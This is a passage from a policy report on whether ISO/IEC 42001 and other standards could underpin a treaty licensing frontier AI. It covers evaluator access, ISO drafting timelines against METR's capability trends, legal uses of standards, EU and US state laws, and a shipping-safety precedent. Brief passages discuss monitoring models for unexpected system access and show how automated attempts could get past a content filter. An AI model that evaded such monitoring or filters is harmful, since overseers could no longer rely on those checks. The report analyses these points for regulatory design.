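Embedded evaluators such as METR have no common rulebook. ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 do not govern their work, because METR is not certifying a management system. The terms come from agreements with each developer, and Anthropic says its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. A developer that disliked a report could offer worse terms the following year. Certification examines a developer in far less depth, but it comes with an accreditor, an appeals process and limits on consultants auditing their former clients. A treaty could write those protections into the terms for embedded evaluators, along with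 a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

Illinois has gone further than either company by making audits compulsory. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This requirement does not by itself set the level of safety that auditors should check for. If Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, auditors in Illinois will have the same difficulty as auditors under 42001.

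The White House has chosen voluntary commitments. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, and in December they agreed on dates to implement it. By the end of December, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, which are meant, among other things, to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet by the same date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

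The published commitments do not mention any ISO standard, although three of the six signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already have 42001 certificates and therefore have auditors. A company could perhaps appoint its certifier to the new role, but a certifier's usual work would not show whether a model accesses systems it shouldn't. An ISO standard could clearly contribute to the "minimum internal standards", and 42001 could meet part of that need, since its controls cover monitoring, event logs and responsibility for both. But it could not set the minimum, because each company would again decide how much unexpected access was too much.

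ISO and IEC have standards better suited to judging models than the one for certifying management systems. ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17065 does the same for bodies that certify products. Under a treaty, an accredited laboratory could test each model before release while an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checked that the developer's records were honest and complete. Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 would give other governments some reason to trust the laboratory's results, but the treaty's parties would have to supply the test method and the pass mark.

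## Revision cycles and the pace of frontier AI

The treaty's parties could ask SC 42 to write the missing test method. Governments would probably trust a method from SC 42 more than one from a single laboratory, but Larkfield might replace the model they wanted to test before the method was published.

### From proposal to publication

ISO numbers the stages of a project from 00 to 60. The table sets them beside the history of ISO/IEC 42001.

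| Code | Stage | What happens | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Preliminary | The committee explores an idea | Advisory group formed, October 2019 |
| 10 | Proposal | National bodies vote on starting a project | Justification study approved, April 2020 |
| 20 | Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | Project plan approved, October 2020 |
| 30 | Committee | The committee comments on a full draft | Finished by late 2022 |
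| 40 | Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | British comments closed, 2 January 2023 |
| 50 | Approval | They vote again on a final draft | Final draft dated 22 September 2023 |
| 60 | Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | 18 December 2023 |

According to ISO (2026), a draft passes the enquiry stage if at least 75% of the national bodies that vote approve it, and the final draft needs the same majority.

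ISO/IEC JTC 1 dates the advisory group to October 2019, so 42001 took just over four years from first discussion to publication, and 38 months from the project plan. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month before the deadline that AI Standards Hub (2022) gave British readers for comments on the draft. SC 42 could still have changed the draft to cover chatbots, but a major rewrite would probably have required another round of voting. The final draft, listed by ISO/IEC (2023), followed less than nine months later.

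A committee normally chooses a track of 18, 24 or 36 months when it starts a project, and can change it later. Filip's *WG 3 (Trustworthiness) Opening Plenary Report* (2024) asked SC 42 to move one project from 18 to 36 months and another from 24 to 36. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) granted both requests and gave two other projects nine more months each. The next table shows the timetables of four documents that were unfinished in mid-2026.

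| Document | Start | Latest known target | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment 1 to ISO/IEC 22989, on generative AI | Registered October 2023 | European publication, March 2027 | 41 months |
| ISO/IEC 42102, a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities | Registered August 2023 | April 2027 | 44 months |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, on verification and validation | SC 42 agreed to ballot the proposal, April 2022 | July 2026 | About 50 months |
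| ISO/IEC TS 25568, on risks in generative AI | Project began February 2025 | January 2027 | 23 months |

Of the four documents, the one on verification and validation is closest to what a licensing laboratory needs, and it has taken the longest. SC 42 set the July 2026 target when it granted the project a nine-month extension. It also granted a nine-month extension, over the United Kingdom's objection, to the taxonomy, which ISO/IEC registered in August 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023).

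The amendment to the vocabulary standard shows how long even a short text can take. ISO/IEC (2023) registered it eleven months after ChatGPT appeared. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), is about a dozen pages long and defines terms such as "prompt", "token", "foundation model" and "large language model". National bodies voted on it from August to November 2025, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* still listed it as a draft in June 2026. Three weeks before the vote closed, ISO/IEC (2025) registered a second amendment. The delay does little harm to developers, who don't need ISO to define these terms, but treaty drafters who wanted to take their definitions from 22989 would find no published definition of the kind of model they meant to license.

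SC 42 has a heavy workload. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) counts 40 published documents and 61 active projects, and lists "call fatigue" among the problems of a growing committee. Wide participation also takes time. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that newcomers reopened questions on which the experts had nearly agreed, and one estimated that a new participant needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. But this openness is also much of what would make an ISO text acceptable to a treaty's parties.

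### When the next editions are due

ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, after which the committee confirms, revises or withdraws it. The vocabulary standard dates from 2022, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 expects its review in 2027. 42001 and 23894, both from 2023, are due for review in 2028. If SC 42 then decided to revise 42001 on a 36-month track, the second edition would appear in about 2031. The committee could also start a revision at any time without waiting for a review.

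Neither standard appears to be under revision now. The ISO and IEC catalogues listed both as current in March 2026, and the committee's business plan mentions no revision of either. The working group responsible for 42001 has an "assessment of possible revision" of its existing work on its 36-month list, which suggests that it is in no hurry. Europe adopted the 2023 text of 42001 in March 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). SC 42 is preparing ISO/IEC 42003, separate guidance on implementing 42001, but ISO still listed that project at stage 20 in June 2026.

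The committee's plan also places some frontier subjects five or more years away. One working group lists a possible topic related to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and the group on testing lists systems that keep learning after release.

A new edition also takes time to come into full effect. After ISO released a new edition of its quality management standard, ISO 9001, in September 2026, Global ACI, an international association of accreditation bodies, published rules for moving certified companies to it. Their reference number includes the date 30 September 2029, which suggests a three-year transition. A treaty could set a shorter deadline for a handful of frontier developers.

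### How far models move in that time

METR measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at about half the tasks that take a skilled programmer 27 hours.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months.

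| ISO track | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | From a starting point of 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 5 | 32-fold | About 860 hours, or 5 months of full-time work |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100-fold | About 2,700 hours, or 16 months |
| 36 months | 10 | About 1,000-fold | About 27,600 hours, or 13 years |

The starting point is the longest time horizon that METR found for public models on its newer and harder tasks. The measure would stop working before the trend reached the 13-year horizon in the last row, because nobody can time skilled people on a representative set of tasks that long.

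The trend could also slow down. METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025, and growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling time of about 4.2 months rather than 3.6. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between. At 4.2 months, the horizon would grow about 380-fold over a 36-month track. If the doubling time were 7.2 months, twice METR's figure, the horizon would grow only 32-fold.

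A horizon on software tasks is also a poor guide to some of the dangers a licensing authority cares about. It bears fairly directly on cyberattacks, which are largely software work, but much less on whether Larkfield's model helps an amateur grow a virus in a laboratory. Even for cyberattacks, a thousandfold longer horizon doesn't make a model a thousand times more dangerous. A model that fails half the time may be useless for a task where the first mistake alerts the defenders.

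But the comparison with ISO's tracks doesn't depend on the exact rate. Even 32-fold growth would take a model from tasks of about three working days to about five months. A test that SC 42 began designing around today's models could miss much of what models could do by the time it was published.

### A text that names no capability

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to write risk criteria, assess foreseeable misuse and name the managers who accept the residual risk. Progress in AI doesn't make these duties obsolete, because none of them depends on whether the model can work alone for an hour or a month.

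The history of ISO 9001 supports the reply. ISO replaced the 2015 edition this year, and Wright (2026) reported the new one on 29 September in *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard for a new era*. Factories installed a lot of new machinery in those eleven years, but they still had to plan their work, check it and correct mistakes, and the standard remained usable with one amendment. If the parties wanted 42001 only to govern how developers run themselves, a review every five years would probably be enough.

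Some parts of the text age faster than others. Only ten months after 42001 was published, SC 42 complained that it lacked controls for generative AI, but did not object to the duties in clauses 4 to 10. Audits can also become outdated even if the text does not. On METR's trend, the horizon grows about tenfold between one yearly surveillance audit and the next. An auditor who found Larkfield's risk assessment adequate in January might find by December that it described a much weaker model than Larkfield's current one.

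The more serious difficulty is that the text lasts because it leaves so much open. Suppose SC 42 could offer the treaty either a general clause or a specific one. The general clause would require a developer to show that its model gives an untrained person no unacceptable help towards a biological weapon. It would make as much sense in 2036 as it does now, but Larkfield and the authority could agree on every test result and still disagree about what is unacceptable. The specific clause would fail any model that raises untrained volunteers' scores on 40 named laboratory problems by ten points or more. It would decide Larkfield's case as soon as the results came in, but it would start to go out of date when someone posted the problems online, or when models began to give help that the problems didn't cover, such as operating laboratory equipment.

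A specific clause can remain useful through some kinds of progress. If every new model raises the volunteers' scores by more than ten points, the clause still correctly bars all of them from sale without further safeguards. A test that every model exceeds is useless for ranking models, but a licensing authority only needs to identify the dangerous ones. The clause would fail at that only if the danger took a form the 40 problems had missed.

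A clause that names no capability can also go out of date when attacks become easier to automate. Suppose a clause allows Larkfield's filter one failure in 10,000 attempts. Someone who types 100 independent attempts by hand has about a 1% chance of getting past a filter that just meets this limit. If software lets him make 10,000 overnight, his chance against the same filter rises to 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

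Drafters have some choice about where to put the provisions that will go out of date. A limit on harm to the public, such as a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe, could still be used to decide cases decades later, provided that someone could estimate the harm. The method for estimating it would need frequent revision, as would any limit that depends on what attackers can do. ISO's timetable is a serious problem for provisions like these, but only a minor one for the rest.

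### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi propose such a division between institutions, with ISO and IEC keeping to the settled problems. Their 50 interviewees included people from rival bodies, which matters because insiders have an interest in their own institution's work. One interviewee remarked that some standards-makers see every problem as one for ISO to solve.

They begin by contrasting AI with ordinary products. A standard that gives the dimensions and performance of a shipping container is detailed enough for a factory to build and test one. For advanced AI, they expect a second layer of documents below the standard, with technical details such as the latest testing methods. Faster-moving bodies, such as MLCommons and the government safety institutes, would write these documents.

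Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives. The first is for newer bodies to replace ISO, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards. But internet companies needed common standards to connect their networks, whereas a safety standard mostly protects other people, so AI developers have less reason to write a demanding one without outside pressure. The second is for ISO to speed up its procedures. Roberts and Ziosi fear that this would weaken the consensus that gives ISO standards their authority, and that ISO would still be slower than its rivals.

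Their case study was fairness in language models, and not all of it applies to mass-casualty risks. Fairness is hard to standardise partly because countries define it differently. One interviewee noted that a system following an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. Governments disagree much less about whether an epidemic is harmful, though they may well disagree about how small its probability must be. The findings about speed apply better, because ISO's stages and tracks are the same for both subjects.

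For a treaty, the proposal's weak point is that most parties would have no vote on the test method. If ISO required developers to use a recognised method and a consortium wrote it, Larkfield's licence would depend mostly on the consortium's document. To keep the decision with governments, the parties could set up a council to approve or reject each specification within, say, 60 days, which is far shorter than any ISO track.

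What counts as settled would also change. A method for testing filters that is new this year might be routine after three or four rounds of licensing, and SC 42 could then standardize it with much less argument.

### Faster routes within ISO and IEC

SC 42 has several quicker procedures. A Technical Specification usually needs fewer votes than a full International Standard, because it can go from the committee draft to a single final ballot, but the record so far is mixed. ISO/IEC dates the start of TS 25568 to 12 February 2025, and the draft plan it circulated with the proposal ran to 20 January 2027. The committee draft went out in May 2026, which left about eight months for comments, the final ballot and publication. The Technical Specification on verification and validation has already taken more than four years.

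An amendment changes only part of a standard, so it should take less time than a complete one. But the amendment on generative AI has taken longer than many complete standards. This may be partly because it amends a vocabulary, which has to suit every other project in the committee.

Publicly available specifications look more promising. An outside organisation can write one and submit it for approval, so most of the drafting is done before the committee begins. A committee can also develop one itself and, according to the ISO proposal form, can start without the formal ballot for new projects. SC 42's ballots for new projects last twelve weeks, so skipping one saves nearly three months. Under a separate fast-track procedure, a member can put an existing standard straight to a vote.

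Roberts and Ziosi warn that both routes expose the text to less scrutiny and so increase the risk that companies will shape it to suit themselves. That risk is considerable for licensing, because if an association of developers wrote the test and the committee only voted on it, applicants would in effect have written their own test. The parties could reduce the risk by accepting such texts only from public bodies, or by having independent laboratories try the test on models with known dangers.

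### Safety institutes as drafters

Public safety institutes could supply such texts, and they can publish a method without a vote by national bodies. Roberts and Ziosi describe the institutes as technically strong and quick, but find their links with SC 42 weak.

An institute that wrote a specification would need to keep it up to date, and its government could cut its budget or change its mission. The text would also represent only one country, or a network of countries that doesn't include China. ISO's process is slower, but every national body gets a vote, and the text stays in force when a government changes. For a treaty, the institutes are better suited to writing the tests for each round of licensing than to replacing SC 42.

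Developers' participation matters too, because they know most about the newest models. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from ISO's work, since they had no tradition of taking part and little incentive to learn the procedures. However, at least one developer is involved, as the proposed leader of TS 25568 has an address at Alibaba, a Chinese company that trains its own large models.

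### An American project on frontier AI

One project targets the gap in the ISO catalogue. On 16 June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write INCITS 594202x, a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) is an American body that ANSI accredits. The framework is meant to cover the full risk management process for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and ANSI names cyberattacks and biological threats among the risks.

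ANSI gave no stage or target date for the project. In June ANSI was still looking for contributors, so drafting had probably only just begun. A conference session on the subject, planned for 29 July, was to include speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The head of the Frontier Model Forum was to chair it, which suggests developers are taking this project more seriously than some of them have taken ISO's.

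A finished INCITS standard could reach SC 42 through the fast track, or American experts could base a new proposal on it. Other countries might object to a text written under American rules with strong support from American companies, and they would be right to examine it closely. The title also describes only a framework for managing risks. If the drafters leave the risk criteria to each developer, as SC 42 did, the standard will suit frontier AI better than 42001 but be no more useful for deciding whether Larkfield gets its licence.

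Even if an INCITS project succeeded, no standards body could respond in time to a sudden discovery, such as a newly published trick that gets past every developer's filter. The authority would need the power to suspend licences itself. Aviation regulators have such a power, and in March 2019 those in China, Europe and the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second fatal crash, long before anyone had rewritten a standard.

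## Ways to write a process standard into law

The gaps in ISO/IEC 42001 would do little harm if officials only had to consider the standard, but a great deal of harm if meeting it were the only test for a license. Legislators also have to decide which edition of a standard counts and whether the public can read it for free.

### Four legal roles

A law can make conformity to a standard the only condition for a licence, or one condition among several. It can create a presumption that an applicant who conforms has met a particular legal duty. Or it can list conformity as a factor for the authority to consider.

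| Role | If the applicant conforms | If the applicant does not conform |
|---|---|---|
| Sole condition | The authority must grant the licence | The authority must refuse |
| One condition among several | The authority goes on to check the other conditions | The authority must refuse |
| Presumption of compliance | The authority treats the matching duty as met unless it has evidence to the contrary | The applicant may prove compliance in another way |
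| Factor to be considered | The authority gives this some weight in the applicant's favour | The authority gives this some weight against the applicant |

Larkfield's release of a model that can help make viruses conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, so the authority would have to license it if the standard were the only condition. If the standard were one of several conditions, the treaty could also limit the help a model may give, and the authority would then refuse the license. But it would also have to refuse a license for a harmless model if the developer's paperwork didn't meet the standard.

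The effect of a presumption depends on the duty it covers. Suppose one article of the treaty requires developers to record who accepted each residual risk, and another forbids releasing models that pose an unacceptable risk. If a 42001 certificate created a presumption of compliance with the record-keeping article, it would save inspectors some work. If the presumption covered the article on unacceptable risk, the authority would have to prove that Larkfield's model was too dangerous, instead of Larkfield having to show that it was safe enough.

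Treating conformity as a factor avoids both problems, but it makes decisions hard to predict. Two officials reviewing the same file could give a certificate different weight, and Larkfield would struggle to show that either had made a mistake.

The European Union relies heavily on presumptions. Since 1985 its product laws have mostly set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that manufacturers who follow this "harmonised standard" comply. For high-risk AI systems, the Commission limits the presumption to the AI Act requirements that the standard covers.

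### Dated and undated references

A law that cites ISO/IEC 42001:2023 makes a dated reference, which fixes the text. A law that cites ISO/IEC 42001 without a year, or cites its latest version, makes an undated reference, so the legal duty changes whenever ISO and IEC publish a new edition.

Dated references keep control with the legislature, but legislatures forget to update them. American federal agencies can incorporate only a specific edition of a standard, so later revisions have no legal force until the agency amends its rule. Federal workplace rules on forklifts, adopted in 1971, still cited a 1969 design standard half a century later.

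Naming an old edition of a management standard could even make the condition impossible to meet. When ISO replaces such a standard, certifiers stop issuing certificates for the old edition after a transition period. If SC 42 published a second edition of 42001 in 2031 and the treaty still named the first in 2036, Larkfield probably couldn't find an accredited certifier to issue the required certificate.

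An undated reference solves that problem by handing part of the lawmaking to a private body. Suppose the treaty has 30 parties, and the national standards bodies of those countries and 20 others vote on a new edition. Approval needs 75% of the 50 votes, or at least 38. The 20 countries outside the treaty and 18 of its parties could therefore change the obligations of all 30 over the objections of the other 12. If the new edition made the impact assessment optional, the treaty would no longer require one.

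The EU cites particular editions of a standard in its Official Journal, so a new edition doesn't take legal effect automatically, but the Commission can add a new one or remove an old one without going back to the legislature. *prEN 18286* (2025), a CEN-CENELEC draft standard for the AI Act, warns users that the presumption of conformity lasts only as long as the standard's reference stays on the published list. A treaty could give the Commission's role to a council of its parties, so that no new edition would take effect until governments had approved it.

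### Law that people have to buy

ISO and its national members sell most of their standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a journalist who wanted to know why the authority had licensed Larkfield's model, or a resident of a country an epidemic might reach, would also have to pay to read the rule.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in March 2024. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because disclosure would harm the copyright holders' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards, though formally voluntary,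 form part of EU law through their legal effects, and people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

The judgment gave only a right of access to documents that an EU institution held. It did not abolish copyright in standards or require ISO to put its catalogue online. The court's reasoning does not apply to ISO/IEC 42001, because 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. But if a treaty made conformity to 42001 a condition for a licence, the same argument would apply more strongly, because developers could not choose another way to comply.

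American courts have moved in the same direction. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards incorporated into law, because its non-commercial copying was fair use. Standards bodies reply that sales pay for their work, and that free access would leave them dependent on governments or on the companies that write the standards. This is a reasonable worry for a body with thousands of standards, but a treaty would need only a few, and its parties could pay ISO and IEC for the right to publish them. ISO and IEC already give some standards away, including their AI vocabulary.

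Public access to a finished standard does not show people how the committee wrote it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) could cite clauses from only one of the main draft standards for the AI Act because the others were still confidential. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had raised the issue with the Commission. For licensing, secrecy during drafting might matter more than the price of the finished standard, because by the time outsiders can read a limit, the committee has already heard the arguments of the companies that must meet it.

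### Why the EU did not rely on ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for a harmonised standard on quality management. But the standards specialist Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final Act. The European standards bodies wrote a new one instead.

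Timing was part of the problem, since SC 42 published 42001 about six months before the EU adopted the Act. But the two texts also have different purposes. 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, whereas Article 17 is part of a product safety law. The European draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, and a note distinguishes this from the quality standard ISO 9001, which includes customer expectations.

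Another difficulty was the freedom that 42001 gives developers. Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to select from a list. Annex A of 42001 works this way. This freedom makes the standard suitable for every kind of organisation, but it was also a reason not to base a legal presumption on it.

Article 17 also lists duties that 42001 does not cover in the form the Act requires. The provider must have a strategy for complying with the law, monitor its systems after sale, report serious incidents and manage its communications with the authorities. A 42001 system could include all of these, but an auditor could not require them in the Act's form.

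The definition of risk in 42001 probably counted against it too, although Smith does not mention this. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had pointed out that the existing international standards address risk from the organisation's perspective. The new draft, like the separate European draft on risk management, instead defines risk in terms of harm, including interference with fundamental rights.

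### What the European standard changes

The draft that CEN-CENELEC circulated in October 2025 follows 42001 closely in places. Notes in the text identify its clauses on leadership, policy and objectives as modified versions of the ones in 42001, and its rule on documenting nonconformities is identical. An annex maps the clauses of the two standards to each other, which should help companies that already hold a 42001 certificate. SC 42's work was clearly useful to the European drafters, even though the law could not simply cite it.

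The changes mostly reduce the provider's discretion.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | European draft |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of the system | The organisation sets them after considering its circumstances | The provider must take account of legal requirements and each system's intended purpose |
| Legal duties | The organisation decides which ones its management system will address | The provider must identify them and plan how to meet them |
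| Meaning of "requirement" | Includes customary expectations | Only what is stated and obligatory |
| Using its own technical methods | No clause requires proof that they satisfy the law | The provider must give objective evidence that every essential requirement is met |
| A new AI system | Changes to the management system must be planned | The provider must assess whether its processes need review |

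If frontier models fell under this standard, Larkfield would have to include a legal limit on biological help in its management system, not just leave it to its lawyers. It would also have to reconsider its procedures when it added a much more capable model. But the draft is still weak on staff reporting of concerns, one of the best parts of 42001. It says that a provider "can" set up a reporting channel, and only recommends that it protect staff from reprisals.

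An annex to the draft also limits the presumption. It shows that the standard covers the Act's duty to have a risk management system only if that system also complies with Article 9, which governs how to manage risks. Well-run procedures therefore do not create a presumption that a provider's risks are acceptable. The separate European draft on risk management leaves the criteria for acceptability to the provider, so neither text would set the limit that Larkfield's case needs.

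CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and its designation changed from prEN 18286, which marks a draft, to EN 18286:2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act.

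The project took 21 months from the approval of the proposal in October 2024 to adoption, which is quick compared with 42001, but adoption came 38 months after the Commission's request in May 2023. The other main standards were further behind. Nannini and colleagues report that CEN-CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work, including publishing six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote at the enquiry stage.

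Meanwhile, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone the duties that the standards were supposed to support. According to Dhiman, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain products that EU safety law already covers. A legislature that makes its law depend on standards may thus have to wait for them. A licensing treaty would face a harder choice, because developers could release models while the licence was postponed.

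EN 18286 is also not a licence. Smith notes that providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, while an outside body examines certain biometric systems. Developers of frontier models have separate duties under the Act and can use the EU Code of Practice to show compliance. So Europe has shown how to turn a management standard into law, but it has not yet used one to decide whether anyone may release a frontier model.

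### Colorado's brief use of ISO/IEC 42001

Colorado was the first American state to impose broad duties on developers and users of high-risk AI. Its 2024 act concerned discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and named ISO/IEC 42001 in two places.

Companies that used high-risk systems had to run a risk management programme. One factor in judging whether the programme was reasonable was its conformity with 42001, the voluntary framework from NIST or another recognised framework that was at least as strict. The act also offered a defence to a company that had found and corrected its own violation, if it otherwise complied with a recognised framework. Dhiman notes that both 42001 and the NIST framework could support this defence. A certificate would not have excused a company that had not found and corrected its violation.

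Colorado has since removed both provisions that gave 42001 a legal function. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill that repealed the law and re-enacted it in a substantially revised form, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, lists the duty of care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences among the removed provisions.

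*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that the new law applies from 1 January 2027 and that the 2024 act never took effect. No court ever had to decide how much legal protection conformity to 42001 gave, so Colorado is an example of how to draft such a provision but provides no evidence of how one works. Texas has a related defence. A law in force since January 2026 protects some companies that find their own violations through internal reviews while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 could arguably qualify, though the law does not name it.

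### Describing standards in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers. It requires large ones to publish a framework describing their approach to several subjects, including dangerous capability thresholds, security and the use of outside assessors. The first subject listed is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices.

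The law does not name 42001 or require conformity to any standard. Larkfield could say that it based its management system on 42001 and that its own specialists chose the biological tests. It could perhaps also say that it had studied the international standards and found little in them on viruses. Either answer would give the public some information without stopping the release.

But SB 53 also requires a large developer to implement its framework and comply with it. If Larkfield promised in its framework to follow ISO/IEC 42001 and then abandoned its impact assessments, it could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer's own promise would give the voluntary standard legal force. This is clever, but it encourages vague promises, because a cautious lawyer would advise Larkfield to write only that the standard "informs" its approach.

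International standards have another small role in SB 53, which requires California's Department of Technology to consider thresholds in those standards when it recommends updates to the law's definitions. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such thresholds, but a later standard might.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, and under both, large frontier developers must explain how they incorporate national and international standards. Neither state offers a presumption of compliance for following those standards. In Illinois, the annual audits due from 2028 could at least give an outsider a reason to check whether a developer had done what it described.

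### The ISM Code

The closest treaty precedent comes from shipping. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep. The official inquiry also blamed the company's managers, who had dismissed captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut.

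The ferry already had to meet detailed rules on its construction and equipment under the SOLAS convention, the main treaty on ship safety, but the accident exposed bad management. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in 1993. A new chapter of SOLAS made the code compulsory for passenger ships, tankers and some other types from July 1998, and for most other large cargo ships from 2002.

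Much of the Code would be familiar to a 42001 auditor. The company must write a safety policy, assign responsibilities, prepare for emergencies, report accidents and failures, and carry out internal audits. It must also appoint a person ashore with direct access to the highest level of management, and state that the captain has overriding authority on safety. These last two requirements are much more specific than ISO/IEC 23894's advice to identify individuals "with authority to address AI risks".

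The Code uses the verb "should" throughout, and one sentence in SOLAS makes its requirements mandatory. This simple conversion would work badly for much of ISO/IEC 23894. It works better for the Code because most of the Code's sentences refer to something an inspector can look for, such as the person ashore. Under the Code, the management system should also ensure compliance with mandatory rules and regulations. ISO forbids its own standards from explicitly requiring such compliance.

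SOLAS requires one certificate for the company and another for each ship. A company that satisfies the Code receives a Document of Compliance for particular types of ship, so a company approved to run tankers cannot use that approval for passenger ferries. Each ship needs a Safety Management Certificate, which shows that the company and the crew follow the approved system on board. If the company loses its document, all its ships lose their certificates. Neither the document nor the certificate shows that the hull is sound or the lifeboats work. SOLAS requires separate surveys and certificates for those.

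| What the inspector checks | Ships | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The company's management | Document of Compliance, valid for up to five years with yearly checks | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| Whether the system works in a particular case | Safety Management Certificate, with at least one check within five years | A review of how the developer applied its system to one model |
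| The thing itself | Surveys of construction, fire protection and life-saving equipment | Tests of the model against fixed limits, which no treaty has set |

The technical rules can be very specific. Once the passengers on a ship have assembled in their lifejackets, the crew must be able to launch all the survival craft needed for everyone on board, fully loaded, within 30 minutes of the signal to abandon ship. An inspector can time the launch and refuse a ship that takes 45 minutes, even if its manuals are excellent.

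SOLAS also solves the problem of old and new editions. It refers to the ISM Code as amended, but an amendment takes effect only through the treaty's own procedure. An amendment adopted by IMO's safety committee enters into force on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. A government that objects in time is not bound. States therefore keep control of the text, but it can change without new ratifications. An AI treaty could use this procedure for a text of its own, or to approve successive editions of 42001.

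### Whether the ISM Code made ships safer

Ships have become much safer since the Code. Insurers counted more than 200 large ships lost each year in the early 1990s and only about 30 in 2024, even though the world fleet had grown. But over the same period satellite navigation spread, tankers got double hulls, and ports inspected foreign ships more often. The Code may have contributed to the fall in losses, but these figures don't show how much.

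In 2005, a group of independent experts studied the Code's effects for IMO, mainly by surveying governments, companies and seafarers. They reported tangible benefits where companies had embraced the Code as part of a safety culture, but they could not establish statistically that it had reduced accidents. Respondents may also have been keener on the Code than non-respondents. Many complained about paperwork, which the experts recommended reducing.

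Bhattacharya's *The effectiveness of the ISM Code* (2012) drew on interviews with managers and seafarers in the tanker trade. Managers saw the system as a success, but crews often saw it as paperwork and held back accident reports for fear of losing their jobs, partly because their employment was insecure. The same problem could arise at Larkfield, where an engineer with valuable shares in the company might hesitate to report a failed filter a week before release.

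Relying on the certificates can be risky. The American cargo ship *El Faro* sank in a hurricane in October 2015, killing all 33 people on board. The company and the ship held valid certificates under the Code, but federal investigators named an inadequate safety management system among the causes.

The evidence therefore moderately supports making a management certificate one of several conditions, as SOLAS does. No evidence supports making it the only condition, because no large ship under SOLAS has ever sailed with just a management certificate.

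### Where the comparison with ships fails

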